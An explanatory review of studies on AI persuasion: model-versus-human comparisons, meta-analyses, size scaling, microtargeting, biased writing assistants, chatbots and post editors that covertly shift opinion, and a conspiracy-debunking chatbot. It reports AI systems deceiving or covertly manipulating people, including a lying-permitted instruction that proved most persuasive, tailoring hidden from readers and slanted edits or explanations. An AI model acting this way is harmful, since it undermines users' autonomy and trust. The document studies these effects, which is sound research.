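Newer models were more persuasive. Among the small models, Claude 3 Haiku beat Claude Instant 1.2, and among the large ones, Claude 3 Opus beat Claude 2, which had beaten Claude 1.3. Human arguments were still the most persuasive on average, but their lead over Claude 3 Opus was not statistically significant. This is weaker evidence of equality than Bai and colleagues', because Anthropic did not test how well the data fitted a difference of zero. Successive Claude models differed in more than size, and only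 later experiments with many models examined size separately.

Anthropic's control condition doesn't rule out the most obvious problem, a demand effect, in which participants change their ratings because they think the researchers expect it. Participants in that condition read arguments against indisputable facts, such as the temperature at which water freezes, and hardly changed their ratings. But people can reject an absurd argument and still raise a rating about space exploration by a point to meet the researchers' expectations. Most participants in the main study changed their ratings by one point or not at all, so even a small demand effect would matter.

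The scores also average over all four instructions, including the one that allowed lying, which was the most persuasive overall. A campaigner willing to lie could have used that instruction every time and done better than the average. Anthropic's comparison with human writers does not show how Claude 3 Opus would have ranked without that instruction, which an honest campaigner could not have used.

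### How the texts differed in style

Model and human messages had similar effects but read quite differently. Bai and colleagues ran their messages through software that counts types of words. The table's scores for analytic thinking and authenticity also come from word counts, so a low authenticity score reflects impersonal language, not dishonesty.

| Feature | Model | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Words of more than seven letters | 25.6% | 21.5% |
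| Reading level (US school grade) | 12.3 | 11.1 |
| Analytic thinking | 82.8 | 58.9 |
| Authenticity | 7.5 | 30.0 |
| "I" and similar words | 0.01% | 0.66% |
| "We" and similar words | 2.57% | 1.47% |
| Negations such as "not" | 0.78% | 1.93% |

The models almost never used "I", whereas people drew on their own lives. The overall emotional tone did not differ significantly, but readers rated the writers of the models' messages about seven points less angry on a 0–100 scale. They also rated them three to four points better informed and more logical, and nine points less inclined to tell stories.

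Other comparisons mostly agree. Carrasco-Farre (2024), in *Large Language Models are as persuasive as humans, but how?*, found that model arguments had more complex grammar, were harder to read and used more moral language than human ones. In the live debates of *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, GPT-4 relied on logic and facts, while the human debaters wrote more simply and appealed more to similarity and trust. Some of these differences come from the researchers' instructions. In the debates, for example, they told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at a time and not to address its opponent directly unless the opponent did so first, which partly explains why it wrote less than the humans and used "you" less often.

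Bai and colleagues used mediation analysis to test whether style explained the effects. This method estimates how much the type of message changes a reader's impression of the author and how much support for the policy differs with each point of that impression, then multiplies the two. If model messages make authors seem four points more logical, and each point goes with 0.1 points more support, the indirect effect is 0.4 points. The results suggest that model and human messages were similarly persuasive for different reasons. Model messages gained 0.40 points of support from a stronger impression of facts and evidence and 0.28 from a calmer voice, while human messages gained 0.72 from seeming more original.

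But the researchers randomized the messages, not readers' impressions of the author. A reader who has just come to support a smoking ban may judge the author logical for that reason, and the calculation would give the same result. Bai and colleagues warn against treating that result as proof that the impressions changed readers' minds.

Anthropic's comparison of four instructions is a more direct test, because the same models argued for the same claims in different styles. Logic and evidence, including false evidence, worked better than emotional and rhetorical language. This supports the idea that the analytic style helps models, at least on subjects that are new to most readers, but it doesn't show how much of the benefit depends on deception. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a review of the field, points out that a model could also mislead people by selecting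 and arranging true facts, which would be harder to detect than made-up ones.

### What the pooled average hides

Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A meta-analysis of the persuasive power of large language models*, combined seven studies with 17,422 participants, including the experiments by Goldstein's and Bai's groups but not Anthropic's. They included only direct comparisons between a language model and human persuaders, and their search ended in May 2025. They converted the results into 12 estimates of Hedges' g, which is Cohen's d with a small correction for sample size. They averaged these estimates using a random-effects model, which does not assume that every study measures the same true effect.

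The average difference between AI and human persuaders was 0.02 standard deviations in the models' favour, with a 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.09. On a scale with a standard deviation of 30 points, that is 0.6 points, with an interval from −1.4 to 2.8. The difference would be near zero whether both were very persuasive or not persuasive at all.

The estimates also varied a good deal, and about 76% of that variation came from something other than chance differences between samples. The studies used models from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and five of the estimates came from conversations. The human persuaders included paid amateurs and state propagandists. Some studies measured attitudes to policies, one counted quiz answers, and another asked only how convincing people found messages about vaccination.

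Hölbling and colleagues found that model, format and topic made no significant difference when tested separately, but together explained 82% of the variation between studies. Conversations did better than single messages by 0.49, health topics better than politics by 0.22, and GPT-4 better than Claude by 0.24. GPT-3 also did better than its successor GPT-4 by 0.22, which is hard to believe.

The researchers warn that this analysis may fit the data too closely. In their list of studies, every GPT-3 estimate came from single messages and every Claude estimate from conversations. GPT-4 appeared in both formats, but its conversations were about politics and its single messages about health. The 12 estimates cover only seven combinations of model, format and topic, and the analysis fits six numbers to them, so almost any set of results would have fitted well. GPT-3's supposed advantage over GPT-4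 rests on just two studies of health messages, which measured different outcomes. Experiments that vary only the format would better test whether conversation is more persuasive than static text.

The average rose from slightly below zero to slightly above it as the studies were added in order of date. Better models may explain the rise, but the newer studies also used more conversations. None of the models was recent enough to bear on the 2026 results in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, which tested models including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4.

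Huang and Wang, in *Is artificial intelligence more persuasive than humans?*, also found that AI and humans were about equally persuasive across 121 experiments with 53,977 people, but they included many kinds of AI communicators, such as virtual assistants and robot journalists. The average for language models depends more on which studies are included. Taherinezhad, Maier and colleagues (2026), in *AutoSynthesis*, had a system of AI agents repeat the meta-analysis, starting with the search for papers. The system combined 20 estimates from eight studies, five of which were in the original analysis, and got an average of 0.14, with an interval from 0.06 to 0.23.

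Taherinezhad and colleagues, who include two of the three people who wrote the original meta-analysis, call the results broadly similar because they differ by less than 0.20. By that standard, an average ten times as large as the original would also have counted as similar. The original average is compatible with no difference, but the automated one shows a statistically significant advantage for AI. At least one of the extra studies should have been excluded because it measured which messages people preferred rather than whether the messages persuaded them. The question given to the system also allowed comparisons with any text not written by a language model, including neutral texts, and almost any argument will look persuasive next to those.

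## 2023 to 2025: larger models and tailored messages

If models from 2022 to 2024 could already match human writers, later ones might be much more persuasive than people. Models were growing, and larger models did better on most other tasks. Models could also write a different message for every voter, which no campaign could afford to have people do. In large experiments, mostly with short political messages, researchers tested whether larger models and tailored messages were more persuasive.

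### Larger models

A language model's size is its number of parameters, the numerical values that training adjusts. In *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* (2024), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues studied 22 models with publicly available parameters, ranging in size from 70 million to 72 billion. They gave each model the same extra training on 10,000 examples of instructions and good answers, to separate the effect of size from that of differences in training. They also included GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, two leading commercial models of the time whose sizes are secret.

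Each model wrote three messages of about 200 words on each of ten US policy positions, such as abolishing the electoral college. In April and May 2024, 25,982 American adults each rated one position from 0 to 100. About a fifth of them read nothing first, a twentieth read a human-written message that had worked in an earlier study, and the rest read a message from one of the models.

A model of average size moved opinion by 5.77 pp, with a 95% interval from 4.07 to 7.48. Larger models did better, and the researchers' planned analysis described the relationship with this formula:

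Effect = a + b × log(size)

Here log is the natural logarithm, a sets the overall level and b is 1.26. Multiplying the size by ten always adds the same amount, whatever the starting size:

b × log(10 × size) − b × log(size) = b × log(10) = 1.26 × 2.303 ≈ 2.9 pp

Going from 7 billion to 70 billion parameters therefore adds 2.9 points, and adding another 2.9 points takes a model with 700 billion. Each additional point requires a model about 2.2 times as large.

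Still, 2.9 points is half the average effect, and this formula sets no upper limit on the effect, so it doesn't support the paper's claim that the leading models were "barely more persuasive" than models a tenth of their size. Direct comparisons support the claim better. Neither Claude 3 Opus nor GPT-4 Turbo was significantly more persuasive than Qwen1.5-7B, which has 7 billion parameters, and no model did significantly better than the messages written by humans.

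The published version, *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (2025), dropped the word "law" from the title and compared the logarithmic curve with four others. A log-logistic curve, which rises and then levels off, fitted best. The researchers had assumed that the two commercial models had 300 billion parameters each. According to the log-logistic curve, a model with 3 trillion parameters would be less than one point more persuasive than those models, and one with 30 trillion would be 1.25 points more persuasive. The logarithmic curve gives gains of 2.9 and 5.8 points.

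The data only weakly favour the log-logistic curve, which levels off, over the logarithm. It did clearly better on one standard measure of fit, but the two scored almost the same on another that penalizes complicated formulas more heavily. When the researchers left out each model in turn and predicted its result from the others, the average error was 1.40 for the log-logistic curve and 1.47 for the logarithm. Unconfirmed reports put GPT-4 at about 1.7 trillion parameters. If both commercial models were that large, the evidence for levelling off would be stronger.

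### Coherence and staying on topic

To find out why larger models did better, Hackenburg and colleagues measured the messages' length, vocabulary, reading level, and moral and emotional language. None of these reliably predicted how persuasive a model was, but a cruder score did, which gave a message one point each for being in readable English, addressing the assigned issue and arguing the assigned side. Models that averaged 2 or less had no estimated effect on opinion, and persuasiveness rose steeply between 2.5 and 3. Once the analysis controlled for this score, model size no longer significantly predicted persuasion.

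This suggests that small models did worse mainly because some of their messages failed completely, for example by being muddled or arguing for the wrong side. Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo already scored 3 out of 3, so making them larger could not help in this way.

The researchers are cautious about this explanation because they did not randomize the score. Passable and excellent messages also both get full marks, so a perfect score means only that the leading models had stopped making basic mistakes, and their arguments could still improve.

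The benefit of size also varied by issue, with a standard deviation of 0.87 around the average of 1.26. A tenfold increase in size might therefore add about one point on one issue and nearly five on another. Messages about affirmative action had small effects at every model size, while those about veterans' healthcare had larger effects that kept growing up to larger model sizes.

These results are for single messages from general-purpose models that had no information about the reader. Training a model specifically to persuade might raise the ceiling, which the researchers estimated at about 12 points. A 2026 model may also write more persuasive messages than a 2024 model for reasons other than size. The same group later tested size and specialized training in conversations.

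### Political messages written for one reader

For *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) built a website that sent people's survey answers to GPT-4 while they waited. The 8,587 American participants gave ten details about themselves, including age, religion, occupation and party. In the main condition, GPT-4 received one to nine of these details and wrote about 200 words to persuade that person, with instructions not to reveal that it knew anything about them. Other participants read a generic message, a message tailored to false details, or nothing. The table gives the persuasive effects in percentage points.

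| Position argued for | Generic | Tailored to the reader | Tailored to false details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against stronger digital privacy rights | 6.37 | 8.02 | 8.03 |
| On sanctions against China | 11.94 | 7.29 | 4.21 |
| On support for NATO | 8.37 | 5.62 | 0.96 |
| On renewable energy | 1.07 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| Weighted average | 6.20 | 4.83 | 3.12 |

On average, tailored messages did 1.4 points worse than generic ones, but the difference was not statistically significant. The reported P value implies an interval of about −3.6 to 0.8 points for the benefit of tailoring, so a large benefit is unlikely. Each extra detail about the reader added 0.13 points, which is also indistinguishable from zero. The renewable energy results are not very informative because support was already close to the maximum.

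Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that the best arguments for a policy may be the ones that appeal to most people. GPT-4 may also have had a poor idea of what different groups believe, or put readers off with stereotypes by treating every Democrat as the average Democrat. The tailoring was also subtle. Readers of correctly tailored messages were only 4.3 points more likely than readers of generic ones to say that the message would persuade someone somewhat like themselves. A campaign with better data or a better prompt might gain more from tailoring.

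### Advertisements matched to personality

In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) reached the opposite conclusion after seven small studies with 1,788 participants in total. In the first, they asked GPT-3 for one iPhone advertisement for an enthusiastic extravert and another for someone reserved and quiet, then checked whether extraverts preferred the first. Later studies tested messages about trainers and exercise, and speeches on climate policy, with some texts matched to moral values such as loyalty or fairness. Of the 33 effects tested, 30 went in the expected direction and 20 were statistically significant. Matching worked most consistently for extraversion and openness, and not at all for agreeableness.

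Most of these studies compared a message matched to the reader with one written for a different kind of person. This comparison can overstate the benefit of tailoring, because a mismatched message may put people off. In the NATO results in the table, messages tailored to the reader beat messages tailored to false details by 4.7 points but did 2.8 points worse than the generic message.

Matz and colleagues made the fairer comparison in their last study. They had measured 297 people's personalities six to nine months earlier, and ChatGPT wrote each person an advertisement based on their most pronounced trait. Using a slider that went up to $2,000, people who first saw a personalized advertisement for a weekend in Rome said they would pay $117 more than those who first saw a generic one. The interval around this figure runs from almost nothing to about $230. Comparing each person's answers to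 both versions gave a difference of $58. For Nike trainers, the same two comparisons gave differences of $5 and $2, neither of them significant.

Participants did not pay for anything. The three personalized Rome advertisements printed in the paper are also longer than the generic one and describe more things to do, which might make them more persuasive to anyone. In an earlier study in which each person saw only one version, matching the message to the person raised its ratings but did not significantly change how much people said they would pay or donate.

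Matz and colleagues' results differ from Hackenburg and Margetts's partly because the two studies measured different outcomes. Hackenburg and Margetts measured support for a policy, while Matz and colleagues mostly asked people how persuasive they found a message, which is a weaker test. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky, 2024) also found an advantage for political advertisements matched to personality, and also relied on ratings of persuasiveness. Personality may also be a better basis for tailoring than age or party, but these studies can't show that because they differ from Hackenburg and Margetts's in both the outcome measured and the data used for tailoring.

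In a letter, two members of Matz's group objected to treating the null result as proof that AI can't personalize persuasion. Hackenburg and Margetts agreed in *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), and pointed out that their own study had tried only one model and one way of prompting it.

### Customization on immigration and schooling

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, tested customization again in May 2024, using attitudes as the outcome. One experiment, with 1,862 Americans, was about immigration. The other, with 1,819, was about how far teachers should bring their social and political views into the classroom. GPT-4 argued against the participant's own position in one of four ways:

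- a single generic message;
- a single message tailored to the participant's background and views;
- a six-turn conversation in which GPT-4 had the same background information and argued directly;
- a six-turn "motivational interview", in which it offered no arguments and drew out the participant's own doubts.

The first three approaches were about equally effective and the interview was often the weakest, although the researchers had expected each approach to work better than the one before it. The interview had no significant effect on attitudes to immigration. Typical effects were between 2.5 and 4 points. The experiments could reliably detect only differences of more than about 1.5 points between approaches, so tailoring may still have a smaller benefit.

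Argyle and colleagues also had a model summarize the main argument of every message or conversation. The summaries for tailored and generic messages overlapped heavily, although the full texts differed in style. The researchers saw this as a strength because better arguments in one condition could not explain a difference in persuasion. But it also means that GPT-4 mostly made the same case in different words. A human persuader who knew that a voter ran a farm might choose a different argument, and these experiments provide little evidence on whether that would work.

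### GPT-4 in live debates

One experiment appeared to show that personal data made GPT-4 much more persuasive. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) first reported it in *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*, with 820 participants. The final version, *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, has 900. Participants held short debates over several rounds with either another person or GPT-4. Some of the human opponents, and GPT-4 in some debates, received demographic information about the participant. People's opinions on the topics ranged from weak to strong.

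GPT-4 with personal data was more persuasive than a human opponent in 64.4% of the pairs in which the two were not equally persuasive. Each pair compares a participant who debated GPT-4 with data to one who debated a person, based on how much each agreed with their opponent after the debate. The figure is not the share of people GPT-4 persuaded. If 40 of 100 pairs were tied, for example, GPT-4 would be more persuasive in about 39 of the other 60 and the human in about 21.

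The 64.4% figure comes from the odds ratio, since 1.812 / (1 + 1.812) = 0.644. The odds ratio has a 95% interval of 1.26 to 2.61, so the interval for GPT-4's share of the unequal pairs is 56% to 72%.

In this comparison, GPT-4 both replaces the human and gets the data, so testing whether the data helped requires comparing GPT-4 with and without it. The 2025 paper reported a significant difference between the two (P = 0.04). In September 2026, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues reported in an *Author Correction* that this was a calculation error and that the correct value was 0.07. The data raised the odds of greater agreement by an estimated 48.7%, with an interval from −2.9% to 127.6%. In the 2024 version, GPT-4 without data had not significantly outperformed people either. The experiment therefore shows that GPT-4 with data beat these human debaters, but not how much the data contributed.

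Its size is a large part of the problem. The 900 participants were split among 12 conditions, an average of 75 in each. Judging by the width of the interval, personal data would have had to raise the odds by about 53% to produce a significant result. That equals a d of about 0.23, or seven points on a scale with a standard deviation of 30. The whole persuasive effect in Argyle and colleagues' experiments was no more than about four points. A study this small will usually miss a benefit of one or two points, and if the estimate of such a benefit does reach significance, it will be several times too large by chance.

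The debate results don't strictly contradict those of the larger experiments either. Under the same 30-point assumption, Salvi and colleagues' corrected interval runs from about −0.5 to 14 points, and Hackenburg and Margetts's results imply an interval from −3.6 to 0.8, so a benefit of half a point would be consistent with both.

Personal data could still be more useful in a debate than in a leaflet, because the persuader can see how the other person reacts and adjust. Argyle and colleagues' conversations are some evidence against this. GPT-4 had the participants' details and still did no better than it did with one generic message, though the chats lasted only six turns. The 2025 experiment with 76,977 people in the UK tested personalization in conversation on a much larger scale.

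## 2023 to 2026: writing assistants and everyday answers that shift opinion

In the experiments described so far, the AI openly argued for a position. But people also use AI to finish an email, polish a post or look something up, and it may favour one side of an issue while it helps them. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) used the term "latent persuasion" for a shift in opinion caused by a tool that makes some views easier to express than others. This can happen without anyone intending it, because a model can pick up a leaning from its training without its users or developers noticing.

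### How help with writing could change an opinion

Psychologists have several explanations for why people come to believe what they write. According to self-perception theory, people without a firm opinion work out what they think partly from what they have just said or done. Someone who accepts the suggestion "Social media helps families stay close" may conclude that they rather like social media. Another explanation is cognitive dissonance. Writing something they don't believe makes people uncomfortable, and they can relieve the discomfort by changing the belief. The effect may instead come from memory, because writing about one side brings its arguments to mind, and people may still be thinking of them when they give their opinion in a survey.

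An assistant also affects which ideas a writer considers. *Reactive Writers* (2026) compares this to the way news organisations make an issue seem important by covering it. Participants accepted only ideas they agreed with, but they were choosing from ideas an opinionated assistant had suggested. Someone with mixed views could agree with every suggestion and still write a one-sided post. The paper's evidence is not strictly causal, so it takes experiments to show whether opinions change as a result.

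### An assistant that takes sides

Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 Americans to reply to a mock Reddit post about whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone. The others had an assistant based on GPT-3 that suggested a continuation whenever they paused, and they could accept it word by word. Hidden instructions made the assistant argue that social media is good for society when helping one group and bad when helping the other. GPT-3 tended to adopt the opposite view when a writer argued strongly for it, so the researchers repeated the instruction just before each writer's latest sentence.

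Independent judges then rated every sentence in the posts. Each assistant roughly doubled the odds that a sentence took its side, and the average opinion in the posts shifted toward the assistant's view (d = 0.5). Laziness explains part of this, since the assistant most influenced people who finished in under 160 seconds. But the shift was still present in posts that took four to six minutes to write (d = 0.34). Participants wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggested words.

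In a survey after the task, 45% of people who had used the positive assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone (d = 0.22). The negative assistant moved answers the other way by 0.19. Because the people who wrote alone had no help at all, these comparisons mix the effect of the assistant's bias with any effect of having help. Comparing the two assisted groups with each other avoids this problem and shows a gap of about 0.4. Each assistant moved the posts more than twice as far as it moved opinions, so a post written with such a tool is an unreliable guide to what its author thinks.

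Few participants noticed the bias. Only 10% of those who already agreed with the assistant called its suggestions unbalanced, compared with 30% of those who disagreed with it. Participants also recalled what they had thought before the task, and these memories differed between the groups by 14% of a standard deviation. Some people may therefore have changed their minds but believed they had always held their new opinion.

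A demand effect is less likely here than in most persuasion experiments, because only about 14% of participants guessed that the study might be about the assistant's effect on opinions. People may still have wanted their survey answers to match what they had just written. Jakesch and colleagues did not survey participants again later, so the shift could have disappeared within a day. They also made the assistant as one-sided as they could, to find out what such a tool might do. Ordinary autocomplete is much less biased.

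Jakesch and colleagues doubt that new arguments explain the whole effect, because the assistant influenced posts from the first sentence instead of gradually persuading writers. This is weak evidence, since one good suggestion at the start could have the same result. A better test would give some people the arguments without the assistant.

### Contested issues and failed warnings

Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and others ran that test in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026. In the first of two experiments, 1,485 people wrote about standardized tests in education. Some wrote alone, some had an assistant based on GPT-3.5 that favoured the tests, and some read a fixed list of AI-written arguments before writing without help.

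In *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026), the assistant moved opinion by nearly half a point on a five-point scale. That is about 12 points on a 0–100 scale, more than most openly persuasive messages achieve, although coarse and fine scales don't convert exactly. The list of arguments had a smaller effect. Opinions also shifted among the roughly 30% of assistant users who accepted none of the suggested words. These users may have differed from the others to begin with, since they chose to reject the suggestions. In the 2023 experiment, people who disagreed with the assistant accepted fewer suggestions. If the same was true here, the comparison probably understates the shift.

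The two versions of the paper explain the list result differently. The preprint attributed part of the assistant's influence to people putting biased views into their own writing. The published abstract, reprinted in beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users’ attitudes on societal issues; Synthetic Sources?*, claims only that easier access to biased information doesn't fully explain the effect. The published claim is safer because suggestions arrive while a person is thinking about a particular sentence and respond to what they have written, so they could be better arguments for that person than anything on a fixed list.

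The second experiment had 1,097 participants and covered the death penalty, voting rights for people with felony convictions, genetically modified organisms and fracking. The researchers measured opinions weeks beforehand, so they didn't have to rely on people's memories. GPT-4's suggestions leaned liberal or conservative depending on the topic. Users' opinions again moved towards the assistant's side, while the control group's did not.

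Some participants in this experiment read a warning about the bias before they wrote, and others learned about it right after writing. Neither measure reduced the shift, although similar warnings have helped people resist misinformation. The 1,097 participants were split across the conditions, so the researchers could have missed a small benefit. They suggest that a warning might work better if it appeared next to each biased suggestion. The experiment also didn't test whether the effects lasted. In a later eight-week test, covert persuasion in a chatbot had very little effect.

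### Asking a biased chatbot for information

People who use a chatbot to look something up may not write an opinion at all, so it can influence them only through its answers. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024), Fisher, Feng and colleagues gave 299 Democrats and Republicans a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5 without telling them it might be biased. Participants used it to learn about little-known subjects such as covenant marriage, a form of marriage that is harder to end. Most treated it like a search engine, and about 81% began by asking what the subject was.

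Democrats who used the conservative version became more favourable to conservative proposals than Democrats who used the neutral one. The reported coefficient of 0.98 converts to a d of about 0.54, with an interval from 0.15 to 0.93. This is large for political persuasion, but many participants were hearing about the subject for the first time. On proposals that liberals usually support, the neutral version also moved participants from both parties in the liberal direction, and the liberal version moved them no further. An even-handed description of an unfamiliar policy can evidently make people like it more.

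In a second task, participants played a mayor dividing money between education, welfare, public safety and services for veterans. They submitted a budget to the model, discussed its feedback and then finalized the budget. Democrats advised by the conservative version cut education's share by 5.7 percentage points on average, and Republicans advised by the liberal version cut public safety's by 6.6. The versions used similar persuasive techniques but stressed different things, such as security or fairness. Nearly half the participants asked for the model's opinion, so this was closer to open advice than to latent persuasion. The city was also imaginary, so following the advice had no real consequences for them.

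Just over half of the participants given a biased version noticed the bias, and their opinions shifted about as much as those of participants who didn't. Because the researchers didn't randomize who noticed, this is weaker evidence that awareness offers little protection than the failed warnings in the autocomplete experiment. Fisher and colleagues also propose teaching people about AI, since participants who said they knew more about it seemed less affected. But this pattern was clear only among Democrats in one of the two tasks, and participants who knew more may have differed in other ways.

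In *Hidden Persuaders*, Potter, Lai and colleagues (2024) studied the leanings that models already had, whereas Fisher and colleagues had built the bias into theirs. Of 935 registered US voters, 695 discussed the policies of Joe Biden and Donald Trump with Claude 3 Opus, Llama 3 70B or GPT-4 Turbo for five exchanges. The other 240 wrote down their thoughts on political questions without using AI. The researchers told the models to discuss the policies but did not ask them to persuade anyone, and all three tended to favour Biden.

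Voters divided 100 points between the candidates at the start and end of the experiment. Those who talked with a model gave Biden 1.5 to 2.3 more points than the control group did, depending on the model. The paper's headline figure is much larger because it measures Biden's lead in votes, which grew from 0.7 to 4.6 percentage points. That calculation counts anyone who gave Biden more than 50 points as a Biden voter, so an undecided person who moves from 50 to 51 adds a whole vote.

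It isn't clear that the models' leanings caused the shift. GPT-4 Turbo favoured Biden least but had the largest estimated effect, although the differences between models are well within the margin of error. Undecided voters moved further when a model favoured Biden more strongly, while some Trump supporters became firmer in their views in reaction to obvious bias. The experiment had no neutral or pro-Trump model for comparison, so the shift might have come from the facts in the answers or from something else about the chat.

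In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul and Ibrahim, 2025), voters who discussed a policy issue with a model moved an average of 3.5 percentage points towards that model's position on a measured ideological scale. The paper also found that models can look moderate overall because strongly left-wing positions on some issues cancel out strongly right-wing ones on others. An overall test of political balance would therefore miss the bias a user encounters when asking about one issue.

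### Posts that change in editing

When AI edits a social media post, the changes reach everyone who reads it. Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, asked nine models to draft or improve posts on 13 contested topics while preserving the writer's voice and meaning. Software scored each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour) by comparing it with human-written texts whose stance was known.

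The models often changed the stance anyway. Gemma 3 12B, a Google model, shifted human-written posts towards "in favour" on every topic in the main set except atheism, where it shifted them towards "against". The other models had broadly similar biases. These biases correlated only moderately (0.41) with the opinions the models gave when asked directly. On atheism, the edits and the stated opinions leaned in opposite directions, so asking a model for its opinion is a poor way to predict how it will edit.

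No person checked whether the edits changed what the posts meant. Models tend to write in a warm, upbeat style, and the software may have mistaken some of that for support. When the researchers told the models to take a conservative viewpoint, the pro-abortion shift weakened and sometimes reversed, so the scores respond to real changes of stance. That doesn't show that the scores accurately measured the size of the shift without such an instruction. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) measures distortion more directly, by how people perceive the writer and the writer's opinions.

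Tsirtsis and colleagues then simulated what would happen if many people on a social network used such a tool. At each step, a simulated user's opinion becomes:

New opinion = λ × original opinion + (1 − λ) × average opinion in friends' posts

Here λ is stubbornness, the weight people give to their original opinion. If a user has a λ of 0.3 and an original opinion of 0.40, and their friends' posts average 0.50, their new opinion is (0.3 × 0.40) + (0.7 × 0.50) = 0.47. If AI editing raises the friends' average to 0.55, the user's new opinion is 0.505, just over the midpoint. The user's next post starts from that opinion, and a tool may push it further.

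In simulations on a real Twitter network of about 80,000 users, with 60% of them always using AI to edit their posts, average opinion on abortion moved by up to 8.9 times the initial shift from editing. How far it moves depends heavily on stubbornness. In the simplest version of the model, where AI edits every post and all users are equally stubborn and have balanced influence on one another, the multiplier is:

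(1 − λ) / (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m))

Here m is the weight the edit leaves on the writer's own opinion. With a λ of 0.3 and an m of 0.9, the multiplier is 1.9. In this version, a multiplier of 8.9 needs a λ of about 0.1 or less, meaning people give their original opinion about a tenth of the weight at most. Real users also read news, ignore many posts and may reject an edit that misrepresents them. The University of Oxford's announcement of the study, *AI tools that can steer public opinion fall outside current regulation* (2026), says small shifts could accumulate and move broader opinion. Only the simulation supports this, because the researchers did not measure any real person's opinion.

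The researchers also tested a feature on X that uses the model Grok to explain posts. They used 39 posts from each side of the abortion debate, and Grok's explanations supported pro-life posts more often than pro-choice ones, by an estimated 24 percentage points. They then removed X's instructions to Grok one at a time. Without an instruction to challenge "mainstream narratives", the bias was no longer statistically significant. A platform can therefore change the slant of its explanations with a single instruction, although this experiment didn't measure the effect on readers.

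### ChatGPT's memory before the 2026 midterms

A chatbot's answers can also depend on what it has stored in memory about the user. Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy tested this with 160 ChatGPT users in five US states in the last days before the November 2026 midterm elections. A browser extension submitted the same election questions through each person's own account, twice with memory on and twice with it off. An Anthropic model and an OpenAI model rated the answers from −3 (favours the Democrats) to +3 (favours the Republicans) without being told which ones had used memory.

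Memory moved answers towards the user's own party by an average of 0.10 standard deviations, or a little under a tenth of a point on the seven-point scale. Answers with memory were at least a point closer to the user's party 19% of the time and at least a point further away 14% of the time. The shift among Republicans was not statistically clear on its own. ChatGPT recommended a candidate outright in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. The researchers found no substantial differences in tone or sources, so the slant seems to come from what the answers emphasised, as it did in Fisher and colleagues' budget task.

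These results are preliminary and rely on AI judges. On a simpler measure that needed no judges, turning memory on for Democrats reduced the share of answers that named the Republican candidate first from 56% to 48%. The audit measured answers, not voters' opinions. The slant it found is much weaker than the one Fisher and colleagues gave their models, and it favours the side the user is already on. In Potter and colleagues' experiment, Biden supporters who talked with pro-Biden models hardly moved, partly because many had already given him all 100 points.

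## 2024 to 2026: conversations that correct or plant false beliefs

Tailoring political messages to a reader's age, party or religion did little to make them more persuasive. A conversation can be tailored in a different way, because people can explain why they believe something and the persuader can answer those reasons. Researchers tested this on belief in conspiracy theories, which psychologists often regard as almost immune to evidence. The usual explanation is that people hold these beliefs because they satisfy a need, such as for certainty or a sense of control, that facts don't address.

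### DebunkBot

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, suggested a simpler reason why rebuttals fail. Believers often know a lot about their theory, and two people can believe the same theory because of different evidence, so a standard rebuttal may never touch what convinced either of them. The researchers used GPT-4 Turbo, now an old model, to build a chatbot that could answer each person's own evidence. It became known as DebunkBot. The experiment had five steps:

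1. Participants described a conspiracy theory they found credible and the evidence that had led them to it.
2. The model condensed the theory into one sentence, and participants rated their confidence in it from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The researchers excluded anyone who gave it less than 50.
3. The researchers randomly assigned 60% of participants to discuss the theory with the model. The other 40% were an active control group and chatted with it about the American medical system, firefighters, or whether they preferred cats or dogs. Everyone knew they were talking to an AI.
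4. In the treatment group, the model received the participant's reasons and rating and argued against the theory for three rounds. This took 8.4 minutes on average.
5. Everyone rated the same sentence again. Participants in the first of the two studies did so once more after ten days and after two months.

In the first study, which had 774 participants, the conversation lowered belief by 16.8 points more than the control chat did (95% interval 13.8 to 19.7). The second study found a drop of 12.3 points. The standardized effects, d = 1.15 and d = 0.79, make these changes look larger than they are because only believers took part, so their ratings were close together. The figures imply a standard deviation of about 15 points. With a standard deviation of 30, the larger effect would be d = 0.56, which is still several times the effect of a typical political message.

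In the first study, most of the treatment group still thought their theory at least as likely to be true as false. Only 27% ended below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2% of the control group. In Science News' *Talking to a chatbot may weaken someone’s belief in conspiracy theories*, the psychologist Robbie Sutton disputes that the results refute the theory that people believe in conspiracies to meet psychological needs. He compares conspiracy theories to junk food, which leaves people hungry after they eat it.

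How long the effect lasted is more surprising than its size. Belief did not change significantly in the ten days or two months after the conversation. About 14% of participants missed the follow-up, but even if all of them had returned to their original belief, the effect would still have been 12.7 points. By contrast, political conversations with GPT-4o had lost more than half of their effect after a month.

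The conversation also reduced belief in conspiracy theories it hadn't covered. Participants had rated 15 well-known theories before the chat. Ratings of the ones they believed fell by 9.4 points in the treatment group and 3.3 in the control group, and a difference of about five points remained two months later. People in the second study also became more willing to unfollow social media accounts that promoted their theory, though the study measured only their intentions.

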